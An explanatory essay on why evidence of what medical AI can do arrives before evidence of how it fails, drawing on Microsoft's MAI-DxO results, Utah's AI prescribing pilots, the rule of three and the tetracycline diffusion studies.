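# Why capability demonstrations outpace safety evidence when institutions adopt AI

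## What a demonstration shows and what safety evidence must show

Hospitals, health services and government departments now buy AI systems for work that professionals used to do alone, such as reading X-rays, spotting patients who are getting worse or writing up consultations. Developers usually publish evidence of what a system can do long before anyone has much evidence of how it fails. Some of the early evidence is impressive, as when IBM's Watson beat two champions on a television quiz show in 2011. These institutions then have to decide whether a result from elsewhere is a good enough guide to what will happen in their own wards or offices.

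A *capability demonstration* is a public or vendor-run showing that a system can do a task well, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), a contest win or a product demo. *Safety evidence* shows how often, how badly and for whom a system fails in the conditions in which people will use it. An *adoption decision* is an institution's choice to buy, switch on or keep using a system. A hospital makes one when it installs a chatbot on every ward computer and again each time it renews the licence, but a doctor who privately puts a question to the same chatbot does not.

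Evidence of capability and evidence of safety overlap. A diagnostic tool that gets more cases right is safer in that one respect, because fewer patients get the wrong treatment. But an accuracy score counts every mistake equally, even though missing meningitis can kill a patient and confusing two harmless rashes only leads to the wrong cream. A tool could therefore raise its score while making more potentially fatal errors. Accuracy on test cases also doesn't measure how people use the answers. A doctor may accept a wrong suggestion without checking it because the last fifty were right.

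Sometimes a demonstration persuades an institution to adopt an AI tool, and safety evidence arrives too late to matter. But a hospital may also buy a tool because an insurer pays for its use, because it comes with software the hospital already runs, or because a nearby hospital has it. In those cases, both kinds of evidence may have had little influence on the decision.

### One success and all the uses to come

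A capability claim is about what can happen, so one good case settles it. A horse that clears a two-metre fence once has shown that it can, even if it refused ten times first. Showing that the horse is safe for children to ride takes a different kind of evidence, which no single ride can supply, because a safety claim covers all future uses. For medical AI, these include use on patients nobody picked for the test and use by staff at the end of a night shift.

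In a 1988 article on public experiments, the sociologist Harry Collins drew a related distinction between experiments and *displays of virtuosity*. The people running an experiment do not know how it will turn out, and other specialists argue with them about what the result means. In a display of virtuosity, the performers have practised, know what will happen, and are performing for people who cannot easily check the details.

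Collins's main example was a train crash staged by Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran nuclear power stations. On 17 July 1984, in front of invited guests and television cameras, the board sent an unmanned train at about 100 miles an hour into a flask of the type that carries spent nuclear fuel. The crash wrecked the locomotive but the flask held, and the board presented this as proof that moving spent fuel by rail was safe. The crash was not faked, but the board's engineers learned little from it because they already expected the flask to survive after years of calculation and testing. Viewers took this one crash to represent every accident a flask might be in. The environmental group Greenpeace disputed the choice of flask and the way the board had set up the collision, but viewers at home could not tell whether those details mattered.

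Collins compared this with another crash from the same year, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration crashed an old airliner by remote control to test a fuel additive meant to prevent fireballs. The planners had hoped for a display, but the plane burned. The event became an experiment again, and specialists went back to arguing about what had gone wrong.

A vendor's product demo is usually a display in Collins's sense, because the vendor picks the cases and has run them before. The demo is fair evidence that the system can handle those cases, but poor evidence about any others.

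### What 83% leaves open

Much medical AI research is closer to an experiment than the flask crash was, but it still does not address most of the safety question. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in the journal *Science* of the company's Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The software runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses, according to the Chinese technology news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026).

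Microsoft tested the system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it diagnosed 83% correctly, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean news site inews24. Physicians who could consult textbooks and the internet got 36% right, and those who couldn't got 22%. On a second set of cases from US emergency department records, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Microsoft also estimated that the system's diagnostic costs were a third to a half as high.

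These differences are too large to be due to chance, so the system can clearly do this task. With 304 cases, the margin of error on the 83% is about four percentage points either way.

It is harder to say what the difference means for a hospital. The Fox Business article *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported a comparison with generalists. In practice such cases go to specialists or to teams from several departments, and IT之家 pointed out that the study included no specialists. The choice of comparison group changes the headline figure a good deal. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported a score of up to 85% for the same system, "more than four times" the physicians' rate. The system's score was nearly the same in the 2026 figures, where it was about 3.7 times that of physicians without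 references and 2.3 times that of physicians with them.

The system got about 52 of the 304 cases wrong. A hospital would want to know whether those answers were near misses or would have led to dangerous treatment, and whether a doctor reading them would have noticed the errors. The simulation "did not establish patient outcomes" (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). That evidence would have to come from a study with real patients, like the one on which Microsoft has partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

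Journal cases have another peculiarity: every one of these patients had something to find. Most people who walk into a clinic with a headache do not. A tool that is brilliant at naming rare diseases might also name them in healthy people, and the 83% would not reveal it. Researchers therefore report several measures of accuracy side by side:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a system flags.
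- *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly leaves unflagged.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of the system's alerts that are true cases.
- *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The third measure depends heavily on where the institution uses the tool. For example, a hypothetical warning system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be run on 10,000 patients in two places.

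| | 1 patient in 100 has the condition | 1 patient in 5 has the condition |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 2,000 |
| True cases flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| True cases missed | 10 | 200 |
| False alerts | 990 | 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 69% |

The software is identical in both columns. In the first setting, eleven out of twelve alerts are false, and nurses will soon learn to ignore them, which is dangerous when the alerts are for a condition such as sepsis. AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it measures how well the model ranks patients, and it stays the same whether the hospital sets the alarm to go off ten times a day or a thousand.

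A buyer who sees only an AUC or a benchmark score has a precise number that may have little to do with the buyer's own patients. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, argue that this is the usual situation. Many organisations have no evaluation staff, so they use whatever scores are available, and those scores give weak guidance on where a particular deployment will fail. They propose that an institution write down what would count as success and as harm in its own setting before choosing what to measure.

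### The rule of three

Serious harms are usually rare, so even an institution that measures the right thing on its own patients needs data from many uses to show that these harms are rare enough.

Suppose a system causes harm in a fraction *p* of its uses, and suppose each use is independent of the others, like tosses of a weighted coin. The chance that one use goes by without harm is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* uses in a row go by without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now suppose an institution has seen exactly that: *n* uses and no harm. By the usual convention, statisticians discard any value of *p* under which such a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The largest value that survives is the solution of

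(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate after *n* uses with no harm is about 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

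To rule out a harm that occurs in 1 use in 1,000, an institution needs 3,000 uses without harm, because 3/*n* equals 1/1,000 when *n* is 3,000. (The exact formula gives 2,995.) If one harm occurs, the 3 becomes roughly 4.7, and the institution needs about 4,700 uses, with no second harm, to rule out the same rate.

In an emergency department with 50,000 visits a year, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 50 harmed patients annually. A demonstration would almost never reveal a rate that low. The 304 cases used to test MAI-DxO were ample to establish its accuracy, but even 304 real uses without a single harm would have ruled out only harm rates above 1%.

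Ordinary experience would not reveal it either. A doctor who uses a tool with a 1-in-1,000 harm rate a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and will reasonably start to trust it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the result *calibration debt*, a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence warrants. Reliance grows with satisfactory use, and severe failures are too rare to reduce it. They add that institutions seldom adopt obviously broken systems at scale, so the systems in wide use tend to be those whose faults are hard to see. Their paper is a perspective piece that does not measure the effect, but the arithmetic supports their argument.

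The bound of 3/*n* is also the best case, because it holds only if reviewers notice every harm, future patients resemble past ones, and the system stays the same. If reviewers catch only half of the harms, the true bound is twice as high. If 10 of the first 100 patients are over eighty, a clean record rules out only harm rates above 26% for that age group. IT之家 reported that much of MAI-DxO's gain came from better underlying models, and a vendor can swap in a new model overnight. The swap may well improve the tool, but strictly speaking it also resets the count of clean uses to zero.

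### Counting patients in Utah

Utah's state government has written this kind of counting into its terms of approval. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a *regulatory sandbox*, in which the state relaxes a particular rule for one company for a limited time. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had allowed it to let an AI issue first prescriptions for acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire, scans their face with a phone, and receives a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

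The pilot has three stages, according to the company's description reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or has been passed to a human by the system. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

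An earlier Utah pilot with the company Doctronic covers renewals of existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the likely error rate after each stage.

| Pilot | Patients so far, with no harm | Harm rate not yet ruled out |
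|---|---|---|
| Nolla, end of first stage | 100 | up to 3% |
| Nolla, end of second stage | 500 | up to 0.6% |
| Doctronic, end of real-time review | 250 | up to 1.2% |
| Doctronic, end of later review | 1,250 | up to 0.24% |

If Nolla's 500 patients are in addition to the first 100, the second figure falls to 0.5%. These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. Still, a system that seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000 would complete Nolla's first stage with no serious harm nine times out of ten, and would do the same over 500 patients about six times out of ten.

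The first stage is also limited because two physicians stand between the AI and the patient, so an absence of harm there reflects the AI and the physicians together. The stage measures the AI alone only by how often the physicians agree with it. This agreement, or *concordance*, does not measure patient outcomes, since the AI and both physicians can be wrong about the same rash. The 95% threshold is also fairly loose, because 95 agreements out of 100 are compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of about 10%.

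The acne pilot is still not reckless, because limiting the harm a system can do is another way to make it safe. Nolla's AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that go on the skin, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists patients the AI must turn away or refer, including minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. A severe adverse event triggers a return to full human review. The office's stated principle that "the evidence we require rises with the risk" is sound. A 0.6% risk that nobody has yet excluded is tolerable if the worst likely outcome is an irritated face, but not if the drug controls the heartbeat.

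Doctronic's pilot is the harder case for that reason. It began with 192 drugs for conditions that include hypertension, diabetes and depression. Two hundred and fifty prescriptions spread over 192 drugs average little more than one each, which is almost no evidence about any single drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications before the system can move to lighter review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

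Outsiders had pressed the state for evidence from the start. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) credited the Doctronic pilot with meaningful safeguards, but found little evidence of the system's performance before the launch and no plans for independent evaluation afterward. The state's newer rules partly address these gaps. They call for third-party vetting of new proposals and, for pilots of the acne type, provide for outside auditors to review the AI's decisions.

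### Too early, and then too late

Collecting the 3,000 clean uses takes time, and people disagree about what to do in the meantime. Martin Buxton, a health economist who evaluated Britain's heart transplant programme in the 1980s, remarked that it is always too early to evaluate a new technology until, unfortunately, it is suddenly too late. Health economists call this Buxton's law. There may never be a time when everyone would accept a fair test. At first, the developers can object that the technology is still improving and the staff are still learning, so a poor result would be unfair. A few years later, the hospital has paid for the equipment, the doctors are convinced that it works, and withholding it from half the patients for a trial looks unethical.

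AI systems make the first half of Buxton's remark easier to say, since a better model is always on the way. Eric Bressman, a physician, sees the second half coming in Utah. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) describes an emerging pattern in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate, and deploy first while promising to study performance later. The state replies that companies may propose benchmarks but regulators must approve them. Bressman also argues that passing a medical board exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark for an AI, because a model that excels at test questions may still invent facts or behave unpredictably with real patients. In Bressman's view, the risks "must be measured before deployment, not discovered after harm occurs."

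A serious argument against waiting is that delay can kill patients too. While an institution decides, patients receive the existing care, with its own errors and queues. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the state, in arguing for the Doctronic pilot, pointed out that renewals make up about four-fifths of medication activity and that patients often miss doses because a renewal comes late. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and cannot get an appointment is already at risk. Harm from delay is also hard to see, because a patient who had a stroke while a useful tool was still under review will probably never know that the delay caused it, and so won't complain or sue as a patient injured by a faulty AI can.

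The number of lives lost by waiting for a trial can be calculated once the tool's rates of benefit and harm are known. Suppose a tool prevents one death per 1,000 patients and causes one per 10,000, in a health service that treats a million such patients a year. A two-year wait would lose 2,000 people the tool would have saved and spare 200 it would have killed, a net loss of 1,800 lives. If the two rates were swapped, the same wait would save a net 1,800 lives. The argument against delay is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the tool helps, which is still in doubt before a trial. In Doctronic's pilot, for example, there had been no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also acknowledged that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because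 it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

Governments face this problem in reverse when they decide whether to restrict AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those that wait may leave people exposed. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool can start small and change course more easily than a legislature can, at least until its staff and software depend on the tool.

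The delay argument is therefore strongest where existing care is bad, the possible harms are mild and someone has already measured a benefit. It is much weaker where the only evidence of benefit is a benchmark score. In cases between these two, an institution can often start using a tool and still learn whether it works. If a health service cannot install new software in forty clinics at once, it can choose at random which clinics get it first and compare their patients with those of the clinics still waiting. This takes little extra time, but the service has to plan it before the rollout starts, because there is no comparison group once all forty clinics have the software.

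## How new treatments and tools spread: the tetracycline study and its successors

Few rollouts include a planned comparison group, so researchers usually have to work out afterwards why people adopted a new tool. The best-known attempt dates from the mid-1950s, when the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel traced how doctors in four Illinois cities began to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. They published the full results in 1966 as the book *Medical Innovation*, which for decades was the standard evidence that doctors adopt new treatments because their colleagues have. Other researchers later reanalyzed the data and found that a drug company's advertising explained the pattern better.

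### Four cities and one antibiotic

Tetracycline went on sale in November 1953. Coleman and his colleagues studied doctors in Peoria, Bloomington, Quincy and Galesburg, concentrating on general practitioners, internists and paediatricians, who were most likely to need the drug. According to Burt's *Social Contagion and Innovation* (1987), they interviewed 126 of the 148 such doctors in the four cities. They did another 102 interviews, mostly with doctors whom the first group often named as friends or advisers, for a total of 228. Each doctor said where they turned for advice about treatment and which three or four colleagues they most often discussed cases with. The researchers could use the answers to map who talked to whom in each city.

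People misremember dates, so the researchers also checked pharmacy records. Roughly once a month for 16 months, they looked at prescriptions from three consecutive days and dated each doctor's adoption by the first tetracycline prescription they found. This method could date an adoption too late but never too early. If a doctor wrote one tetracycline prescription a week, any given three-day check had about an even chance of missing it. By the end of the 16 months, 109 of the 125 doctors with usable records had adopted the drug.

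Well-connected doctors adopted tetracycline sooner. Coleman and his colleagues concluded that its use had spread through informal talk between doctors, especially in the first months, because people look to each other for guidance when a choice is unclear.

Part of their case rested on the shape of the adoption curve. Let *y* be the share of doctors who have adopted and *k* a constant. If doctors decide independently, a fixed fraction of the holdouts adopts each month:

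d*y*/d*t* = *k*(1 − *y*)

This curve climbs fastest at the start, when there are the most holdouts. If doctors catch the habit from one another, the number of existing adopters matters as well:

d*y*/d*t* = *ky*(1 − *y*)

When doctors pick up a new drug from colleagues who already use it, adoption follows an S-shaped curve. It is slow at first, because almost no one is using the drug yet, and fastest when half the doctors have adopted it. Coleman and his colleagues reported that the curve for well-connected doctors looked more like this kind of contagion, while the curve for isolated doctors looked more like the result of independent decisions.

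An S-curve is weak evidence of contagion, though. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) points out that a steadily falling price can also produce one if buyers differ in what they are willing to pay. The paper also cites the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain, not because they are copying each other.

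Burt had already weakened the original conclusion. In his reanalysis, he found that contagion was not the main reason the drug spread. Where he did find contagion, it was between doctors who held similar positions in the network and so competed for the same standing, regardless of whether they talked to each other.

### Two mailings a week

Doctors were all exposed to the same sales campaign. Lederle, which launched the first tetracycline product under the brand name Achromycin, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, or about two a week. It also advertised 26 times in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and sent sales representatives to visit doctors. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one representative said.

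Van den Bulte and Lilien added this campaign to the analysis, but they had to estimate its size because nobody had recorded which Illinois doctors received which visits. They counted advertising pages in three widely read medical magazines and assumed that the effect of each page faded by a quarter every month. They could not count the ads in the American Medical Association's journal because librarians had removed the advertising supplements before binding the issues.

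Their model gives the chance that doctor *i* adopts in month *t*, if that doctor has not adopted yet:

*P* = *F*(*a* · *x* + *b* × Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ)

The sum on the right is the share of doctor *i*'s contacts who had adopted by the month before, and *b* measures how much that share matters. If *b* is zero, colleagues' choices make no difference. The term *x* covers everything else, such as the doctor's age, the number of journals they received and the amount of advertising. The function *F* turns the total into a probability.

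| Whose adoption might influence a doctor | *b* without marketing | *b* with marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and discussion partners | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Advice and discussion partners (Burt's measure) | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| Doctors in a similar network position | 0.98 | −0.44 |
| Doctors in a similar network position (Burt's measure) | 0.81 | 0.03 |

In a model without marketing, the odds of adopting tetracycline were two to three times as high for doctors whose contacts had all adopted it as for doctors whose contacts had not. Adding marketing to the model leaves none of the four estimates of this effect significantly different from zero. Raising Lederle's advertising from zero to its peak level multiplies the odds of adoption by about 3.5. Popular doctors had adopted early mainly because they read more journals.

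This is good evidence against the original claim, but it doesn't show that colleagues had no influence. The advertising figure is a national series, so it was the same for every doctor in a given month, and it rose at about the same time as adoption. Anything else that grew over those months would have had a similar effect in the model. One of the four estimates is still 0.53, which would mean 1.7 times the odds, and a sample of 121 doctors may be too small to distinguish that from no effect.

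The doctors' own accounts are consistent with both explanations, marketing and the influence of colleagues. Detail men (drug company salesmen) first told 52% of the doctors about the drug, while colleagues first told only 10%. But 28% named colleagues as the last source they consulted before adopting it, and 5% named detail men. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that a model that doesn't separate hearing about a drug from deciding to use it could miss a moderate effect of colleagues on the decision.

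The study started as a marketing project. The drug company Pfizer wanted to know whether to keep advertising in the American Medical Association's journal, and the sociologists turned that into a question about social networks.

### When colleagues do matter

*Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) is the nearest thing to a reply, and Van den Bulte himself co-wrote it. The study followed a new drug for a chronic viral infection that can destroy organs and kill. It used records of sales calls to each doctor, a much better measure of marketing than advertising pages in national magazines. This time, contagion still had an effect after controlling for marketing, and heavy prescribers influenced their contacts more than light prescribers did.

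The difference between the drugs probably explains the difference in results. Tetracycline was closely related to familiar antibiotics and worked within days, so doctors had little to ask their colleagues about. The treatment that Iyengar and colleagues studied was risky and took a long time to show results, and there was little evidence comparing it with its two rivals, so doctors had good reason to want to know what others were doing.

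Other work points the same way. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found that both marketing and nearby colleagues influenced Manhattan doctors, though contagion added only about 11% to the effect of marketing. Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2007) found that high-status doctors influence which technologies their colleagues choose. In one experiment, Northwestern University researchers persuaded a hospital laboratory to keep quiet about a new blood test for infection and told only two randomly chosen intensive care doctors about it (Imaging Technology News, 2014). Within nine months, 20 of the 36 doctors in the study had used the test. The experiment had no second unit for comparison, but the laboratory's silence makes it much less likely that the doctors were responding to a common outside influence rather than to each other.

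The economists Leila Agha and David Molitor addressed that problem in a 2018 study of 21 new cancer drugs. Some regions adopt every new drug quickly, so fast uptake near the doctor who led a drug's trial might only show that leading researchers work in those regions. Agha and Molitor therefore compared drugs with each other, since the lead investigator's region for one drug was an ordinary region for the rest. Patients in the lead investigator's region were initially 36% more likely to get the new drug, but other regions caught up within four years.

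Copying a heavy user is riskier than copying a lead investigator, who has at least seen the trial data. If one enthusiastic doctor has treated 200 patients without seeing any harm and persuades ten colleagues to adopt the treatment, all eleven are relying on the same 200 patients. By the rule of three, those patients rule out only harm rates above 1.5%.

### Why harm is hard to notice

The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* first came out in 1962, proposed that five attributes of an innovation affect how fast it spreads. Van den Bulte and Lilien applied them to tetracycline, which did well on all five.

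- *Relative advantage* is how much better the innovation is than what people use already. Tetracycline had fewer side effects than its three main rivals and cost patients the same.
- *Compatibility* is how well it fits people's values and habits. Doctors in the 1950s were already enthusiastic about antibiotics.
- *Complexity*, which slows adoption, is how hard it is to understand or use. Prescribing another antibiotic took no new skill.
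- *Trialability* is how easily people can test it on a small scale. A doctor could start with one patient.
- *Observability* is how visible the results are. An acute infection clears up within days or it doesn't.

Trialability and observability both favour capability demonstrations. A radiologist who tries an AI tool for a month will find out whether it saves time, and may well see it catch a fracture they had missed. If the tool overlooks a tumour, nobody learns of it that month. The cancer may turn up a year later in another department, where no one connects it with the software. Rogers observed that preventive measures spread slowly because their benefit is that something bad doesn't happen.

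The surgeon Atul Gawande has drawn a similar contrast between two nineteenth-century innovations. Anaesthetics spread in months, while aseptic surgery took decades, according to Cognition and Culture's *The spread of medical innovations*. In October 1846 a Boston dentist showed an audience of surgeons that a patient who breathed ether did not scream, and surgeons in London were using ether by December. Nobody could demonstrate the benefit of clean hands in a single operation, because the infections they prevented would have appeared days later and in only some patients.

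Visible results can also mislead. In the 1950s, researchers spent several days with each of 88 general practitioners in North Carolina. They found that two-thirds of the doctors gave antibiotics to every patient with a respiratory infection, without trying to find out whether a virus was the cause. Antibiotics do nothing against viruses, but most people with colds get better within a week or two anyway, so each recovery would have looked like a success for the drug.

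In the late 1950s doctors began to report that tetracycline permanently stained the teeth of some children who had taken it while those teeth were forming, a harm that no trial on a few patients would have revealed. By then most of the Illinois doctors had been prescribing it for several years.

Doctors did respond to evidence of harm once they had it. Chloromycetin, a rival antibiotic, held 38% of its market in June 1952. That summer the American Medical Association warned doctors about its side effects, newspapers covered the story, and the US Food and Drug Administration took it off the market for a time. Its share fell to 5% by October and had recovered only to 10% by September 1953, two months before tetracycline arrived. Part of tetracycline's appeal was therefore a claim about safety, which the Chloromycetin scare had made doctors care about.

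Doctors' individual experience could not have produced the same result. Chloromycetin's most feared side effect is bone marrow failure, which is usually fatal, and later estimates put the risk at very roughly 1 in 30,000 treatments. At that rate, a doctor who had prescribed it a thousand times would have had about a 97% chance of never seeing a case. Someone had to collect reports from across the country and publicise them, and doctors needed other antibiotics to switch to.

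*Innovation adoption* (2024), a paper in economic theory, models buyers who know that bad news may come from earlier users. Some wait to let others take the risk, and everyone adopts after enough time passes without a breakdown. Waiting is sensible if somebody would notice and report a failure, but otherwise the lack of reports is very weak evidence of safety.

### Hospitals that copy each other

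Doctors in the tetracycline study chose for their own patients, but a hospital also has to think about how it looks to regulators, insurers and other hospitals. James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell studied this concern in 1997, using data on total quality management at more than 2,700 US hospitals. Hospitals had borrowed this method from manufacturing to improve everyday work.

Hospitals that took it up early adapted it to their own problems and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to install the standard version and gained legitimacy instead, meaning that outsiders saw them as well run. Ties to other hospitals helped early adopters work out a version that suited them, but pushed later adopters towards the standard one.

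*Distinguishing among Mechanisms of Social Contagion in New Product Adoption* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Choi, 2011) separates two processes that both look like imitation. In social learning, buyers find out about benefits and risks from earlier users. Under normative influence, they do what they think a proper member of their group should do. Only social learning passes any safety evidence from one hospital to another, and that evidence comes from the first hospital's patients. A late adopter that buys a tool to conform may never test it, and surveys show that many US hospitals use prediction models they have not checked on their own data.

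Quality management differs from software, and a standard version can be safer if changing it would introduce errors. Still, the study is a reason not to read too much into a long list of customers, since hospitals that joined later may have done so because others already had.

### From promising report to standard procedure

In 1981 the sociologist John McKinlay described the career of a typical medical innovation in seven stages:

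1. A promising report appears, often about a handful of patients.
2. Doctors and hospitals adopt the innovation.
3. The public comes to expect it, and the state and insurers endorse it by paying for it.
4. It becomes standard procedure, and doctors publish observational reports with no proper comparison group.
5. Researchers run a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.
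6. If the result is bad, the profession denounces the trial.
7. Support wears away and the innovation falls into discredit, often as a replacement arrives.

In McKinlay's account of how medical innovations spread, the trial comes fifth, after hospitals have bought the equipment and insurers have started to pay. Computer-aided mammography spread the same way. McKinlay wanted the trial to come first, before the state gave its backing.

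In a 1973 review of heart studies from 1971, the cardiologist David Spodick found that 9 of 16 studies of drugs and other medical treatments used a control group, while none of the 49 studies of surgery did. According to the National Academies' *Effects of Clinical Evaluation on the Diffusion of Medical Technology*, doctors often depart from what controlled evaluations recommend, because many other factors also influence what they adopt and abandon.

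But McKinlay's sequence describes innovations that failed. Many treatments pass a trial and stay in use. Doctors also sometimes drop a treatment before it reaches stage five, the randomised trial. In 1962 a prominent American surgeon reported that freezing the stomach relieved ulcers, and hospitals rushed to buy the machines. The ulcers came back within months, so doctors could easily see the failure without a trial. Most had given up freezing before a randomised trial in 1969 confirmed that it worked no better than a sham treatment.

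Regulation can also change the order of the stages. Since 1962 the United States has required drug companies to show that a new drug works before they sell it, so the cancer drugs in Agha and Molitor's study had been through clinical trials before most doctors could prescribe them. No such rule applies to surgical techniques or to much hospital software.

### What buyers say they want

Adoption records show what people did, but researchers have to infer why. Researchers can also ask people, using a *discrete choice experiment*, in which participants choose repeatedly between hypothetical products that differ in several attributes. Researchers then work out from the choices how much each attribute matters to them.

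von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, ran one with 114 German radiologists between September 2020 and March 2021. Each radiologist faced ten choices between two AI tools and the option of taking neither.

| Attribute | What the tools could offer | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 10%, 30% or 50% | 38% |
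| Application | Marking lesions on routine scans, shortening MRI scans, or sorting screening mammograms | 32% |
| Quality | Same as the radiologist, or better | 22% |
| Provider | Scanner manufacturer, imaging software company or startup | 8% |
| Price per scan | €3, €6 or €9 | Not ranked |

The analysis assigns each level a score. Dividing the difference between two scores by the effect of one euro gives the price radiologists would pay for the improvement. Going from 10% to 50% time saved raised the score by 0.829, and each extra euro lowered it by 0.161, so the extra time saved was worth about €5.16 per scan. By the same calculation, going from "same" to "better" quality was worth about €3.01, even though "better" meant finding abnormalities that the radiologist would have missed after long inspection. Price mattered more than any of the ranked attributes over the range of prices offered.

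Every tool in von Wedel and Hagist's final experiment was at least as good as the radiologist, so the results don't show that radiologists care more about speed than about patients. The researchers had originally included a third quality level, "worse", but in early tests with five radiologists, people avoided any tool that had it, whatever else the tool offered. The researchers removed it so that it would not obscure the effect of the other attributes. Participants could then choose a tool for the time it saved without accepting harm to patients. The early tests suggest that few radiologists would have bought a tool they knew to be unsafe, whatever its price.

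Payment may also explain part of the result. Germany pays its outpatient radiologists by volume, and three-quarters of the sample worked in outpatient practice. Von Wedel and Hagist suggest that quality might count for more if the health system paid for it.

The wider literature has the same gap on safety, but a different attribute ranks first most often. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies of patients, clinicians and the public, which covered 163 attributes. Effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the 30 situations they compared. They classed only one attribute as safety, and it ranked last in its study, which was about screening for an irregular heartbeat by smartwatch or phone. Effectiveness partly covers safety, but hardly any of these experiments let people weigh a tool's benefits against a separate risk of injury.

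Even fewer studies let respondents weigh the type of evidence behind a tool. The German experiment left it out, and the review has no category for it. One of the reviewed studies, by Nathaniel Hendrix and colleagues in 2021, included "supporting evidence" among six attributes when it asked 91 US primary care providers about AI for breast screening. Sensitivity mattered most to them, and supporting evidence was the only attribute the researchers did not list as important. That may reflect the format more than the providers' priorities. If the card states a tool's sensitivity as fact, respondents have little reason to ask how anyone knows it, whereas a real buyer gets the same number from a salesperson and has to decide whether to believe it.

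Stated choices can differ from purchases for other reasons too. Participants in an experiment don't spend money or have to connect the tool to an old record system. The German radiologists had an 81% chance of picking an average tool over no tool, yet only 35% of them said they planned to invest in AI. These 114 radiologists had answered a mailing to two professional associations, in a country with more than 9,000 fully trained radiologists, and were probably keener on AI than most. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which such experiments predicted over 93% of real choices, but none of the 27 studies compared participants' answers with what they later bought or used.

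### The doctor who can still say no

People readily bring up safety when researchers let them talk freely. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in the United States who work in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, or who study people who do. Four factors shaped whether professionals used a tool: their background, their beliefs about the model, the consequences for themselves, and the effects they expected on others, such as patients and employers.

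One interviewee in medicine said it was unclear whether there was any consensus that the models "are safe to use", and that some clinicians struggle to "judge what's a really good model". Several people saw low-stakes administrative work as the natural place to start. Many worried about liability. One said that doctors, unlike algorithms, carry expensive malpractice insurance, and did not want to take instructions from software unless somebody would "take the liability away".

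The interviews show that professionals have concerns which the choice experiments mostly left out. But sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, especially since the researchers found some candidates through the candidates' own published articles about AI.

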